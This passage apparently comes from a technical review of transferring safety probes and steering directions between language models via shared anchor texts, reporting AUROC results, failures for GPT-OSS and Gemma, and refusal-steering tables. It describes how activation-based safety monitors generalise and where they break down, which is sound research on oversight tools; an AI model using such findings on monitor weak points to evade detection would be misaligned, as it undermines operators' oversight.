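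When both the model and the dataset changed, trivia probes from the chosen source averaged 0.861. A probe trained on competition mathematics in one model scored 0.705 on school mathematics in another, higher than the 0.630 an ordinary probe scored without changing models. Safety probes transferred less evenly, scoring 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but 0.651 in the other direction. Toxic-chat consists of real conversations, which lie further from the BeaverTails anchors.

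For model updates, Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's setup, with probes trained on XSTest. After the models were fine-tuned on refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.048–0.081 AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B, while anchored probes combining six layers lost 0.001–0.012. In Qwen2.5-3B, the losses were 0.080–0.098 and 0.033–0.042, respectively. However, anchored probes that used one layer lost 0.065–0.130 in the 7B model, more than the ordinary probes. Much of the six-layer probes' advantage in that model seems to come from combining layers, and an ordinary probe on the same six layers might do as well.

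They also tried three models outside the original trivia and safety pool: OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B. Trivia probes transferred to these models at least as well as they did within the pool, with AUROCs of 0.902, 0.936 and 0.944. On Toxic-chat, the transferred probes scored 0.876, 0.726 and 0.669, compared with 0.896, 0.869 and 0.731 for probes trained on each model. The BeaverTails scores were lower, but these models gave unsafe responses to only 1.0–4.8% of the prompts, or roughly two to ten in a test set of 200, so those estimates are very noisy.

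Transfer failed most clearly for mathematics in GPT-OSS. The transferred probes scored 0.524, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787, so its activations did contain the information. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its weights, which may have contributed to the failure, but it also differs from the source models in many other ways. No measure of how similarly two models arrange the anchors reliably predicted which transfers would work, so an operator would need some labelled examples from the new model to find out.

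### Averaging a direction over several models

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) uses anchors to transfer difference-in-means directions for steering. Kim and Han used one model from each of five families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma) and ten contrasts, including refusal, sycophancy, toxicity, sentiment and mathematics. The 300 anchors came from 15 benchmark scenarios and did not overlap with the contrasting prompts. The method has four steps.

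1. Run the anchors through each model $m$, subtract their average activation and scale each result to length 1. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $\hat A_m$.
2. In each source model, extract the direction $v_m$, scale it to length 1 and compute $\hat A_m v_m$, its cosine with every anchor.
3. Average these lists of cosines over the source models to get $c$.
4. In the new model, compute $\hat A_{\text{new}}^{\top} c$, the sum of its anchor activations weighted by the entries of $c$.

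The last step does not exactly undo the second. In model A above, ignoring the centring, the direction $(1, 0)$ has cosines $(1, 0, -0.6)$ with the anchors. Weighting the anchors by these cosines and adding them gives $(1.36, -0.48)$, which is 19 degrees from the original direction. Maiorca and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse for whole activations, which would recover $(1, 0)$ exactly here. The pseudo-inverse becomes unstable when anchors are similar, so they discard near-duplicates and average the results from several subsets.

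In anchor coordinates, directions for the same contrast had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models. To test detection, Kim and Han trained a logistic regression classifier on the anchor coordinates of prompts from four of five models and tested it on the fifth. When the held-out model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the classifier identified which of the ten contrasts a prompt belonged to 83% of the time, and probes for single contrasts had a mean AUROC of 0.95.

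Some of these tests are easy. The toxicity probe separates toxic comments from news articles, and the ten-way classifier can often succeed by using a benchmark's topic or format. Where both classes came from the same benchmark, the average AUROC ranged from 0.77 for anger against joy to 1.00 for sycophancy. Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families, which requires labelled examples from the model that is meant to be unseen. This hardly affects the results, because a layer five eighths of the way through every model worked about as well.

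### The fifth family

Gemma-2-9B's directions matched those of the other models poorly, with an average cosine of only 0.19 and slightly negative cosines for factual questions and scientific reasoning. When Gemma was the held-out model, ten-way accuracy was 16%, compared with 10% for guessing, and the mean AUROC was 0.74.

Gemma does seem to represent the concepts. Probes trained on Gemma alone had a mean AUROC of 0.922 on Mistral, which would be impossible if Gemma's activations did not separate the classes. The ten-way classifier recognised 87% of Gemma's refusal prompts and 56% of its science prompts but at most 7% in every other category, so it was probably assigning nearly all of Gemma's prompts to those two categories. A shift or stretch in Gemma's coordinates could cause that. In the work of Lee and colleagues, Gemma 2 was also the family whose token vectors had low correlations across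 models.

### Steering with the rebuilt direction

Kim and Han steered Mistral-7B with directions rebuilt from the other four models. The table shows how much each measure changed between steering strengths of −5 and +5.

| Behaviour | Rebuilt direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
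| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The rebuilt direction worked nearly as well as Mistral's own for refusal on the two outside benchmarks, but had less than half the effect on sentiment and emotion. The refusal rate is the share of responses that Llama Guard rates as safe, so a harmless but evasive or garbled response also counts as a refusal. Neither the rebuilt direction nor Mistral's own had a consistent effect on bias. In mathematics, strong steering in any direction, even a random one, cut accuracy from 64% to 15% or less.

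### Anchors or a fitted map

In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) divides methods for aligning models into those that map each model separately to shared coordinates and those that translate directly between two models. Which method an operator chooses affects what they need.

| | Fitted linear map | Anchored probe | Rebuilt direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the new model | Activations on about a thousand texts or more, shared with the source model | Activations on 300–600 anchors | Activations on 300 anchors |
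| Fitting for a new model | One map for each source | None | None |
| Matching layers | Usually by relative depth | Not needed if the probe combines all layers | One layer chosen in each model |
| What it can carry over | Existing probes and steering vectors | Only probes trained on anchor coordinates | Existing differences in means |
| Tested uses | Reading and steering | Reading | Reading and steering |

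With anchors, the two models don't have to run in the same place. One team can send a trained probe's weights and the anchor texts to another team. But Bakker and Louizos used their safety probes' training prompts as anchors, so a team with confidential training data would have to choose anchors from elsewhere, as Kim and Han did.

The methods are closely related. With a single source model, Kim and Han's procedure multiplies the source direction by $\hat A_{\text{new}}^{\top}\hat A_{\text{source}}$. Apart from overall scale, this matrix is the linear map that penalised least squares approaches on the same 300 centred and rescaled anchor activations as the penalty $\lambda$ becomes very large. A heavy penalty suits a sample of only 300 examples, but a map fitted on many more texts with a lighter penalty should work better for a concept encoded in low-variance dimensions.
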